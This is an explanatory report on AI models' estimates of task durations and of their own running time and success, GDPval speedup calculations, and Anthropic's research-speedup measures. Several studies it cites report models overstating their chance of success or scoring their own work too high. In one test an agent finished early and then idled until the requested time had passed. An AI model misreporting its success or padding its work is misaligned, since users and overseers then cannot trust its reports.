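Project history helped older models. Shetty and colleagues describe earlier research in which fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a project's past items gave the best results then available. In another study, models trained on one project did notably worse on others. Neither result shows whether fine-tuning a current model on recorded hours would make its estimates more accurate.

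A simpler remedy is to time a sample of tasks, fit a line relating the model's estimates to the recorded times, and use that line to correct the remaining estimates. This can remove a consistent overestimate, but it can't fix estimates that rank the tasks in the wrong order.

### Inferring human time from which models succeed

Liu and colleagues propose estimating how long a task takes people by looking at which models can do it, instead of asking a model for a duration. Their theory is that tasks only the strongest models can do also take people longer. They gathered results from more than 100 models and agents, and recorded each attempt as a success or a failure.

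They then applied *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students at the same time. Here the questions are tasks and the students are models:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The model's ability is θ and the task's difficulty is b. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The number a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If a is large, a small difference in ability turns likely failure into likely success.

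These difficulties have no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues tied them to time, using 170 METR tasks with known or estimated human times. They fitted a straight line:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line accounts for 81% of the variation in log times (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.82 in natural logarithms.

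Suppose a task of difficulty 0 takes a person 20 minutes. The table shows how long harder tasks take people and the chance that a model of ability 2 succeeds at them when a is 1.

| Difficulty (b) | Chance that the model succeeds | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 20 minutes |
| 1 | 73% | 45 minutes |
| 2 | 50% | 1.7 hours |
| 3 | 27% | 3.8 hours |

If models with an ability below 3 mostly fail at a new task and those above 3 mostly succeed, the task's difficulty is about 3, and the line gives 20 × 2.26³ ≈ 231 minutes, or nearly four hours. The time would be 1.7 hours if the true difficulty were 2, and 8.7 hours if it were 4.

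The difficulty estimates seem stable. When the researchers randomly removed half of the results and recalculated, the new estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the old ones. But this shows only that the method measures difficulty for models consistently, and the conversion to human time could still be wrong.

### How far to trust the conversion

On Cybench, 92.3% of BRIDGE's predictions fell between half and twice the first-solve time, a much larger share than for Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2. On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's typical estimate rose from each category to the next, and its estimates matched the categories much better than the models' did.

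The Cybench result is less impressive than it looks. Liu and colleagues left out every puzzle that no model had solved, which probably removed many of the longest ones. Cybench has only 40 puzzles, so the 92.3% must be 12 of 13, 24 of 26 or 36 of 39. BRIDGE's predictions had an R² of only 0.45 with the first-solve times. If that R² is for log times and the errors follow a bell curve, the remaining puzzles varied so little in length that one well-chosen guess for all of them would have been within a factor of two for about 80%.

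BRIDGE also had an advantage over the two models, because Liu and colleagues had fitted its scale to human times in advance but used the models' answers without any such correction. A fitted line can correct consistent overestimates that rank the tasks correctly. But fitting alone is not enough. When the researchers fitted the same kind of line to a simpler measure, the share of models that solved each task, its predictions were much too short on Cybench.

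Other research suggests that a straight line fits only part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range the relationship was close to a straight line. Within that range, a method like BRIDGE would give a 2-minute task and a 30-minute task similar times, which is another form of compression. This matters for SWE-bench Verified because BRIDGE's estimates for it cluster around 4 to 15 minutes, where the curve is flat.

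The relationship was also much weaker in a larger test. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applied a similar conversion to 1,676 tasks with human completion times and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on tasks not used to fit the line. The average error was 0.86 on the log scale, which is a factor of about 2.4 if the logarithms are natural. When the test tasks came from a benchmark left out of the fit, the correlation varied widely between benchmarks.

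BRIDGE's estimates for GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, look far too short. They were most often about 4 to 15 minutes, whereas OpenAI, which created GDPval, reported that the tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. The grading may partly explain the gap. GDPval has no automatic check for success, so Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro grade the work without expert answers for comparison. If Gemini was too lenient, the tasks would look easy and BRIDGE would estimate short times. The tasks may also take people a long time without being especially hard for models.

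BRIDGE can't replace a model judge for most estimates of time saved. It needs many models to attempt the same task and a way to tell which of them succeeded, and neither is available for something like a chat about a lease.

### When nobody has timed the task

The blog post *WeirdML Time Horizons* shows how far estimates can diverge on longer work. Its author runs WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning tasks, and couldn't afford to pay people to do them, so he asked four models how long a median AI researcher working without AI would take to reach various scores on each task. The models had much more information than a short description, since they also saw examples of code with the scores it had achieved.

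The models' estimates still differed widely, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Before looking at them, the author had made his own guesses for three of the tasks. His guesses were about a third of the models' estimates for a score of 25%, and about an eighth for a score of 95%. If he was right, the models' error was the opposite of compression, because they overestimated the hardest work most.

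He may underestimate how long the tasks would take a newcomer, because he knows his own benchmark well. But his explanation for the gap is plausible. When models estimate that a task would take weeks or months, they may not account for the shortcuts a person with that much time would look for, such as labeling the data by hand.

The author used the estimates to calculate *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 38 hours with the models' estimates, and three to eight times shorter after he adjusted them to match his own. The adjustment changed the growth rate much less, with horizons doubling every 5.7 months instead of every 4.8.

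Poor estimates of human time can still be useful for tracking progress. If every estimate is three times too long, each model's time horizon is also three times too long, but the doubling time is unaffected. A speedup factor calculated from the same estimates would be three times too high.

METR, which introduced time horizons, mostly uses measured times. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR paid skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For tasks without reliable times, it used estimates by human experts or times from quality checks of the tasks. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long experts need, because the professionals were new to the work and someone who did it every day would be faster. Any overstatement carries over to BRIDGE, because Liu and colleagues fitted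 its scale to METR's times.

As models improve, METR needs longer tasks, which are expensive to time. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new set of tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times for these tasks are mostly estimates, but doesn't say whether people or models made the estimates. If models did, METR's new time horizons could contain the same kinds of error as WeirdML's.

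Even measured human times are quite uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's original results, for which METR had treated each task's human time as exact. People differ greatly in how long they take. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by the typical difference between people, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because averaging only successful attempts leaves out people who struggled.

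The doubling time was again more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test what would happen if METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easier ones, and the growth rate could be wrong too.

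## How well models predict their own running time and success

To decide whether to hand a task to a model, a user needs to know about how long the task would take a person, how long the model will take, and whether the model's work will be good enough. Models often overestimate their running time, which makes AI look less useful than it is. They also often overestimate their chance of success, which makes it look more useful.

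Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. With AI, the user spends 15 minutes writing instructions and checking the result, waits while the model runs, and does the whole task by hand if the result is no good. In minutes:

expected time with AI = 15 + running time + (1 − chance of success) × 120

Suppose a model predicts a running time of 30 minutes and a 75% chance of success, when the true figures are 10 minutes and 35%.

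| Running time | Chance of success | Expected time with AI | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (forecast) | 75% (forecast) | 75 | 45 |
| 10 (true) | 75% (forecast) | 55 | 65 |
| 30 (forecast) | 35% (true) | 123 | −3 |
| 10 (true) | 35% (true) | 103 | 17 |

The errors partly cancel here, but the forecast is still far too optimistic. On a task that takes half an hour by hand, the same errors would make the forecast saving too low, because redoing a failed task takes less time. If the user does other work while the model runs, the running time doesn't count and only the error about success matters. The forecast saving on the two-hour task is then 75 minutes, while the true saving is 27 minutes.

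### Forecasts of running time

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 short tasks, including coding, summarizing, reasoning and creative writing. Each model estimated how many seconds it would need for a task and then did the task, usually in under 90 seconds.

| Model | Median of estimate ÷ actual time | Log correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.15 |
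| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.03 |

Only OpenAI's two models typically overestimated their running times. The small open models more often underestimated theirs, and their estimates were almost unrelated to the actual times.

GPT-5 overestimated its running time by a median factor of 7.8 at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 at its highest. More reasoning slows the work, which brings the actual time closer to an estimate that was too long, so Garikaparthi doesn't count the smaller error as better self-knowledge.

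The models were almost always right about which of two randomly chosen tasks would take them longer, but one task usually took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi therefore put together 26 harder pairs, including 11 in which the harder-sounding task was faster. In one of these, a game theory problem took 19 seconds, while an easier piece of technical writing took 27. GPT-5 was right on only 2 of the 11 pairs, and the other models on 5 or 6.

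GPT-5 may well judge duration by apparent difficulty, as Garikaparthi concludes, but 11 pairs are weak evidence. If all four models had been guessing, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one got two or fewer right. In four of the pairs, the durations also differed by less than a second. Difficulty is usually a sensible guide to duration, as the random pairs suggest.

Six further tasks required several steps and tools, such as debugging a project or building a web page. Garikaparthi summarizes the errors as five- to tenfold, but they varied more than that. GPT-5 finished each task in 41 to 75 seconds, and its forecasts were 6 to 26 times the actual duration. GPT-4o's forecasts were 11 and 15 times the actual duration for two quick tasks, and between 0.4 and 2 times for the other four. Those four runs all lasted just over ten minutes, which suggests that a time limit ended them,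 so the closer match may be luck.

Newer agents forecast better. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks, ranging from science questions to long programming and research projects. The agents made their forecasts in one session and did the tasks in another, with no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too long | Average overestimate | Typical error |
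|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | about 3 times | 3.8 times |

Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the second-to-last column but not in the last. For Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, most of the error is scatter, so dividing every forecast by 1.3 or 1.4 would help little. Sol's forecasts are consistently too long, so a fixed correction could partly improve them. None of the three models showed much compression.

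In an earlier test in the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Both forecast about an hour and a half for most of them. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, so its forecasts were about four times too long. Opus took 85 minutes on average, which makes its forecasts look well calibrated, but neither model could tell the long jobs from the short ones.

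Some of the scatter is unavoidable, because an agent may do the same task differently each time. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding problems. Among a model's four runs on a problem, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest.

The models also predicted their own token use, and these forecasts were too low. Their correlation with actual use was never above 0.39. Agents reread their growing history at every step, which can add up to millions of tokens, and the models underestimated this part most. So models don't overestimate every resource their work takes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also spent more than twice as much on predicting a task's cost as on doing the task.

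### What a clock would fix

Garikaparthi attributes the errors to models having learned a great deal about how long tasks take people without observing their own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a fast chip and 20 on a consumer one, and the prompt doesn't specify which chip the model is running on.

Some models' estimates seem to roughly reflect how fast AI works. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's test, the two models that gave shorter times for themselves than for a professional estimated no advantage on short tasks and roughly a tenfold advantage on long ones.

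Feedback may improve a model's estimates of its own running time. After GPT-5 was told how far off its estimate for one task had been, it overestimated its time on five new tasks by a factor of 2.3 on average, compared with 13.2 on five earlier ones. Because the new tasks differed from the earlier ones, Garikaparthi can't say how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

Models are poor at recalling how long they worked, but a clock tool would fix this. In Garikaparthi's test, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and after ten-minute agent runs it answered "30 seconds". Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three newer agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. The answers were almost exact with a tool that showed the elapsed time, and still good without it, because session records are full of timestamps and other clues. When the researchers removed the clues,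 Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents' errors reached a factor of about 2.6.

All three agents could check the time, but their forecasts were still typically off by factors of 2.6 to 3.8. A clock can't show how long an unstarted task will take, or which of two such tasks will take longer. A record of how long similar tasks took would be more useful, and Garikaparthi recommends keeping one.

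Users could also tell an agent how long to work instead of asking for a forecast. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did this, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the requested time.

Agents that finish on time don't always use the time well. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose records the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then waited for the time to pass. For nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent got the same score with the longest requested time as with the shortest, although the longest was typically 16 times as long.

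### Predictions of success

Barkan and colleagues first tested predictions on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task and separately attempted it. All the models were overconfident. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

Researchers often use the AUROC to measure how well estimates separate successes from failures. This is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Like rank correlation, it depends only on the order of the estimates, not their size. Most of the models scored above 0.5.

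The researchers then tested whether failure makes models more cautious. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, any of which it could decline. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and had a 50% chance of being within the model's ability. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

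GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned roughly nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. It turned down more of the tasks to which it gave lower chances of success, though its estimates had not become better at distinguishing tasks it could do from those it couldn't. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so Barkan and colleagues blame the poor results on overconfidence.

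In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software issues and estimated their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, so late in a task it was a worse guide to whether they would succeed than at the start. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

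The researchers turned off reasoning for the short tasks and the contracts, because a reasoning model could solve the task before giving its estimate. Turning it off might have made the predictions worse. But on the longer software tasks, where some models had reasoning on, their predictions were no better than the other models'.

### When an agent reviews its own work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three newer models on 100 harder software tasks, which typically required changes to several files. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another estimated the chance that it would work. The second copy could read the project but not run tests.

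| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after reading the code | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

A user who trusted Gemini's 77% estimate would expect to redo fewer than one task in four, but would have to redo nearly four in five. Gemini's estimates before the work were even worse, averaging 99%, so they could vary little between riskier and safer tasks.

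Reading the finished code didn't help the models tell successes from failures. For all three, the AUROC was slightly higher before the work (0.53 to 0.64) than after it (0.51 to 0.58). With only 22 to 35 successes per model, these differences could easily be due to chance. But Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that sensible-looking code raises a model's confidence even when the code is wrong. For a change to a web browser's dark mode, one model put its chance of success at 45% beforehand because the exact setting needed was uncertain. The estimate rose to 82% after the model read the neat-looking change, which failed.

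Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates during the work, and these mostly fell, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence had risen in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. Three quarters of the way through, Opus 4.5's estimates averaged 17%, which was below its true success rate. Confidence fell by about as much on successes as on failures, so the drop did little to distinguish them. The two studies may have found opposite trends because they used different tasks and models, and because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to review it.

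Prompting the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate worked best, lowering the estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points. Among failed attempts, the share with an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. The cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

When models are overconfident, lowering their estimates makes them more accurate on average, but a user deciding which work to check needs the estimates to fall more on failures than on successes. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount on both, so searching for bugs did not help distinguish them. A simple statistical correction of its ordinary estimates reduced its overconfidence much more than the search did. The other two models' estimates fell more on failures: Opus 4.5's fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 18 and 5. These differences are consistent with a real improvement,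 but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

### Tests on newer models

Overconfidence about success was still common in tests published in October 2026. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted before taking any action whether they would solve tasks in a computer terminal. On two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the models were more overconfident on the harder set, because their predictions fell less than their success rates.

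Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked several models to score their own work on rebuilding programs. The true score was the share of hidden tests the program passed. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored itself too high.

Claude Opus 5 was the clearest exception to the general overconfidence. It usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points, but it passed about 97% of the tests on average, which left little room to guess too high. On one program, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%. The study's two newest agents, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were not included in this test.

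Overconfidence also affects how long agents keep working. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five leading agents estimate at each step how much more of their budget a task would need, and raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. The agents were too optimistic and kept using their budget on tasks that would probably fail. Users therefore wait longer before starting the work by hand.

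### Learning from past failures

One remedy is to estimate the chance of success from outcomes on similar tasks instead of asking the model how confident it is. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested this on finished agent runs, without extra training. On tasks in simulated apps, where failed runs often look successful, the models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.72, while estimates from past runs reached 0.86. The method needs a record of past runs with known outcomes. Because the estimates were made after the work was done, they can help a user decide which results to check, but the test doesn't show how well the method would work for deciding what to delegate.

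Another remedy is to train the model itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state with every action how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. Part of its reward depended on this number:

reward = 1 − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is 20%, a model scores 0.84 on average by stating 20% confidence, 0.59 by stating 70% and 0.80 by stating 0%. The model therefore gets the highest average score by stating the true chance.

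In a text game about household chores, this training cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward. Much of that improvement came from learning that success is rare. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. A model that gave 6% every time would have almost no gap, but its estimates wouldn't help a user judge which tasks were likely to succeed.

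The training also helped the model separate successes from failures. The AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where the model was most confident, the share that belonged to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The model still completed about a fifth of its tasks.

This score mixes the ability to recognize which *tasks* are likely to fail with the ability to recognize which *attempts* at the same task are going badly. Hathidara then separated the two. In the household game, the gain was in recognizing which tasks were likely to fail. In another text game, training also helped the model recognize bad attempts, but only in the early steps.

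Early signs of failure may be harder to find in open-ended work. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examined five larger models on long research questions and found that signs of uncertainty early in a run did not predict failure. These agents often abandon one line of search for another, so early uncertainty may concern a path that the final answer doesn't depend on. The study tested signals that models already give, and training might produce better ones.

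Hathidara's results are for small models in text games, and even there the benefit for delegation was limited. If a user had let the agent attempt only the half of the tasks it was most confident about in the first few steps, it would have succeeded on about 36% of them before training and 35% to 36% after. Once it had seen the result of its first action, the untrained model could already rank whole tasks about as well as the trained one. Training added some ability to rank them before that point.

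## GDPval: model speed against the time of reviewed work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval provides figures for how long experts take to check a model's work and how often they would have to redo it. Experienced professionals based its 1,320 tasks on real work such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared unlabeled outputs from models and a professional.

OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), put leading models at roughly 100 times the speed of experts. But the accompanying paper, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), estimated that GPT-5 would speed up an expert's work by a factor of 1.12 to 1.39 once the expert reviews the output and redoes what fails.

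The larger figure compares an expert's working time with the model's running time. OpenAI noted in the announcement that this comparison leaves out the oversight, iteration and integration that real work requires.

### From 90 to 1.12

For GPT-5, the ratio of expert time to running time was 90. The calculation for reviewed work uses four averages:

- An expert needs 404 minutes to do a task alone.
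- An expert needs 109 minutes to review an output.
- GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes (404 ÷ 90) to produce one.
- Graders rated 39% of GPT-5's outputs better than the expert's own work.

Patwardhan and colleagues treat that 39% as the chance that the expert accepts the output. If the expert tries GPT-5 once and redoes every rejected task from scratch, the average time is:

4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

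The speedup factor is 404 ÷ 360 = 1.12, a time saving of 11%.

The higher figure, 1.39, assumes the expert keeps asking for new outputs until one is good enough. Each attempt takes 113.5 minutes, and an expert who accepts 39% of them needs about 2.6 attempts on average, or 291 minutes. On these assumptions, a model saves time only if the expert accepts more than about 28% of its outputs (113.5 ÷ 404). GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so trying it once would slow the work, with a factor of 0.87.

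The 39% probably includes ties, because in a later comparison OpenAI listed GPT-5 at 38.8% for wins and ties together and 35.5% for clear wins. With 35.5%, the factor for a single attempt falls to 1.08.

The figure for repeated attempts also assumes that every task has the same chance of success. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds 58% of the time on half the tasks and 20% on the rest, which still averages 39%. The expert would then need about 196 minutes for the first kind and 568 for the second, and the speed-up factor would fall from 1.39 to 1.06. An expert would presumably give up earlier on the hard tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues think their calculation also understates the speed-up because experts would improve their prompts between attempts and get faster at reviewing.

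### The cost of repairing a rejected output

The most important assumption is that a rejected output is worthless. An expert who dislikes the layout of a slide deck would probably fix the layout instead of starting again. Lijo therefore varies the repair time from zero to that of a full redo, which gives a speedup factor between 1.12 and 3.56. The table adds two cases in between.

| Time to repair a rejected output | Average time with GPT-5 | Speedup factor | Time saved |
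|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the whole task | 360 minutes | 1.12 | 11% |
| Half as long | 237 minutes | 1.71 | 41% |
| A quarter as long | 175 minutes | 2.31 | 57% |
| No time | 113.5 minutes | 3.56 | 72% |

Some evidence suggests that assuming a full redo is too pessimistic. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate model outputs that had lost to the human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only that 29% of the losing outputs and used the others as they were, the factor would be about 2.2.

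The last row of the table is the maximum speedup, because the expert has to review every output even if they accept them all. A faster model would hardly raise it, since even with no running time the factor would be 404 ÷ 109, or 3.7. Claude estimated that Anthropic's users saved 80% of their time. The same saving on one of these tasks would leave 81 minutes, less than the 109 minutes needed for review alone. But most of the tasks in Anthropic's sample were much shorter, and users may have needed to check less, or checked less than they needed to.

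The ceiling depends on the 109-minute review time, which is how long graders took when they first compared outputs for a task. They had to read the request and the reference files and rank at least two pieces of work. Review might be quicker for someone who already knows the task and has only one draft to read, or slower for someone who has to sign the result. If review took half as long, the ceiling would be about 6.8.

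The 404 minutes are also uncertain, because nobody timed the experts. The task writers reported how long the work had taken, and reviewers corrected obvious errors. If the true average was below 291 minutes and everything else was unchanged, trying GPT-5 once would have added time. The true average could also be higher, since a table of task characteristics in the same paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours for the 220 tasks. That would raise the factor for a single attempt to 1.24 and the ceiling to 5.

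The calculation leaves out the time needed to write the instructions, which can be considerable. GDPval's prompts give the model the full context, and when the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse. The calculation also leaves out the time someone would spend reviewing the expert's own work, which understates the time saved.

### Newer models

GPT-5's figures date from 2025, and models have since done much better on GDPval. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported in April rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

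The conference version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues still gives speedups for reviewed work only up to GPT-5. The newer scores can go into the same formula, with the 404 and 109 minutes and the assumption of a full redo unchanged. The table leaves out the model's running time, on the assumption that the expert does something else while the model runs.

| Model | Wins or ties | Speedup factor with review |
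|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.38 |

These are extrapolations, since nobody has timed experts reviewing the newer models' work. They suggest that the 1.12 figure is out of date. They also show the ceiling starting to matter. For GPT-5, redoing the failed work took more than twice as long as reviewing all the work, but for GPT-5.5 reviewing takes longer than redoing.

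The speed advantage of the model alone has shrunk. OpenAI put GPT-5.2 at more than 11 times the speed of experts. If experts still take 404 minutes per task, GPT-5.2 takes up to 37 minutes, about eight times as long as GPT-5 took. An expert who waited while GPT-5.2 ran would finish only about 1.5 times as fast as without it. On a different benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, OpenAI more recently reported that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, some 47% less than GPT-5.6 Sol. This running time also excludes human review.

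### A price for the errors that get through

GDPval's calculation assumes that the reviewing expert catches every bad output. Real reviewers miss some, and one who hardly checks will look very fast. Lijo, who also reanalyzed the data from METR's first trial, proposes reporting the time saved alongside how many more errors remain in the finished work with AI than without it. An independent auditor who doesn't know which work involved AI would count the errors.

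If AI saves time but lets more errors through, the two numbers give a *break-even cost*:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. It breaks even if each extra error takes 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later, so it is worth using only if an error takes less than ten hours. A wrong color on a slide would take far less than that, while a wrong dose in a care plan could take many times more.

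Lijo applies this to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 0.245 more wrong answers, so GPT-4 saves time overall only if each wrong answer wastes less than about 47 minutes. A client who acted on a wrong answer would probably lose more than that.

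Few studies allow this calculation, because most don't report quality as an error rate. GDPval doesn't either, as nobody audited the work after review.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Review time need not stay at 109 minutes as models improve, because people can check reliable work less. Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn anything up. Let *q* be the share of drafts with an error, κ the average time needed to find an error that is there, *R* the time needed to repair it, and *c* the cost if it gets through. The best checking time is then:

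κ × ln(*q* ÷ *q*₀), where *q*₀ = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

If the share of faulty drafts is below *q*₀, checking isn't worth the time. With κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 minutes, *q*₀ is about 0.85%. A worker should spend about 12 minutes checking a draft from a model that errs 10% of the time, and less than one minute on a draft from one that errs 1% of the time.

In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts in this model still contain an error after checking. Until the AI is reliable enough to use unchecked, improving it makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the worker checks less. This result depends on simplifying assumptions, including that each draft has at most one error and that the worker knows the true error rate.

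A worker who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 10% saves about 12 minutes per task before errors are counted. But ten times as many errors get through, and when the time lost to them is included, the worker loses about 33 minutes per task overall.

### AI reviewers with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short briefs, each with nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. Some briefs had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or two swapped digits. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time and could check every figure in nine lookups. Its prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes spent and each missed error as 10 hours lost.

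In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts had an error. Lijo gave the reviewer the same 40 drafts with either the true rate or a false rate of 3%:

| | Told 30% (true) | Told 3% (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with no lookups | 0 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Final briefs with an error | 0% | 22.5% |

With the false rate, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft, which saved about 21 minutes under the times set in the prompt. The missed errors added an average of 135 minutes per draft. The reviewer corrected every error its lookups exposed, so the whole difference came from checking less. A warning that the stated record was unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

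Skipping the full check was the better choice if the 3% error rate in the reviewer's prompt was true. The check took 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of a ten-hour error would lose 18 minutes on average. Checking would save time only if the error rate was above 4.5%. When Lijo stated the true rate in a separate test, the reviewer checked everything at 10% and above, and usually nothing at 2%. A false rate of 10% would therefore probably have done no harm here. A false rate is dangerous when it is low enough to make checking seem pointless, and models that overstate their chance of success could easily report such a rate.

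The experiment covers one reviewer model with its costs spelled out, so it provides little evidence about other models and no direct evidence about people. It was also too small to detect anything except big effects. The 95% confidence interval for the 22.5-point difference runs from 10 to 35 points.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Lijo had planned to compare the two, but Claude Haiku 5.5, which wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and the final briefs had no errors either way.

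## How Anthropic measures AI's effect on its own research

Anthropic has tried three ways of measuring how much Claude speeds up the company's research: asking staff, counting code and having Claude rate the work. Speedup is harder to measure in research than on GDPval, which consists of separate tasks that each end in something an expert can review. Research at an AI company has no fixed list of tasks, and people change what they work on as their tools improve.

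These measurements affect Anthropic's safety decisions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automated research is a plausible cause. A low estimate of AI's effect is therefore evidence that the company hasn't reached the threshold.

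| Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Survey of 132 staff | 50% higher productivity |
| Early 2026 | Survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% to 700% higher productivity |
| March 2026 | Poll of 130 research staff | About 4 times the output |
| April to June 2026 | Code per engineer | 8 times as much as in 2024 |
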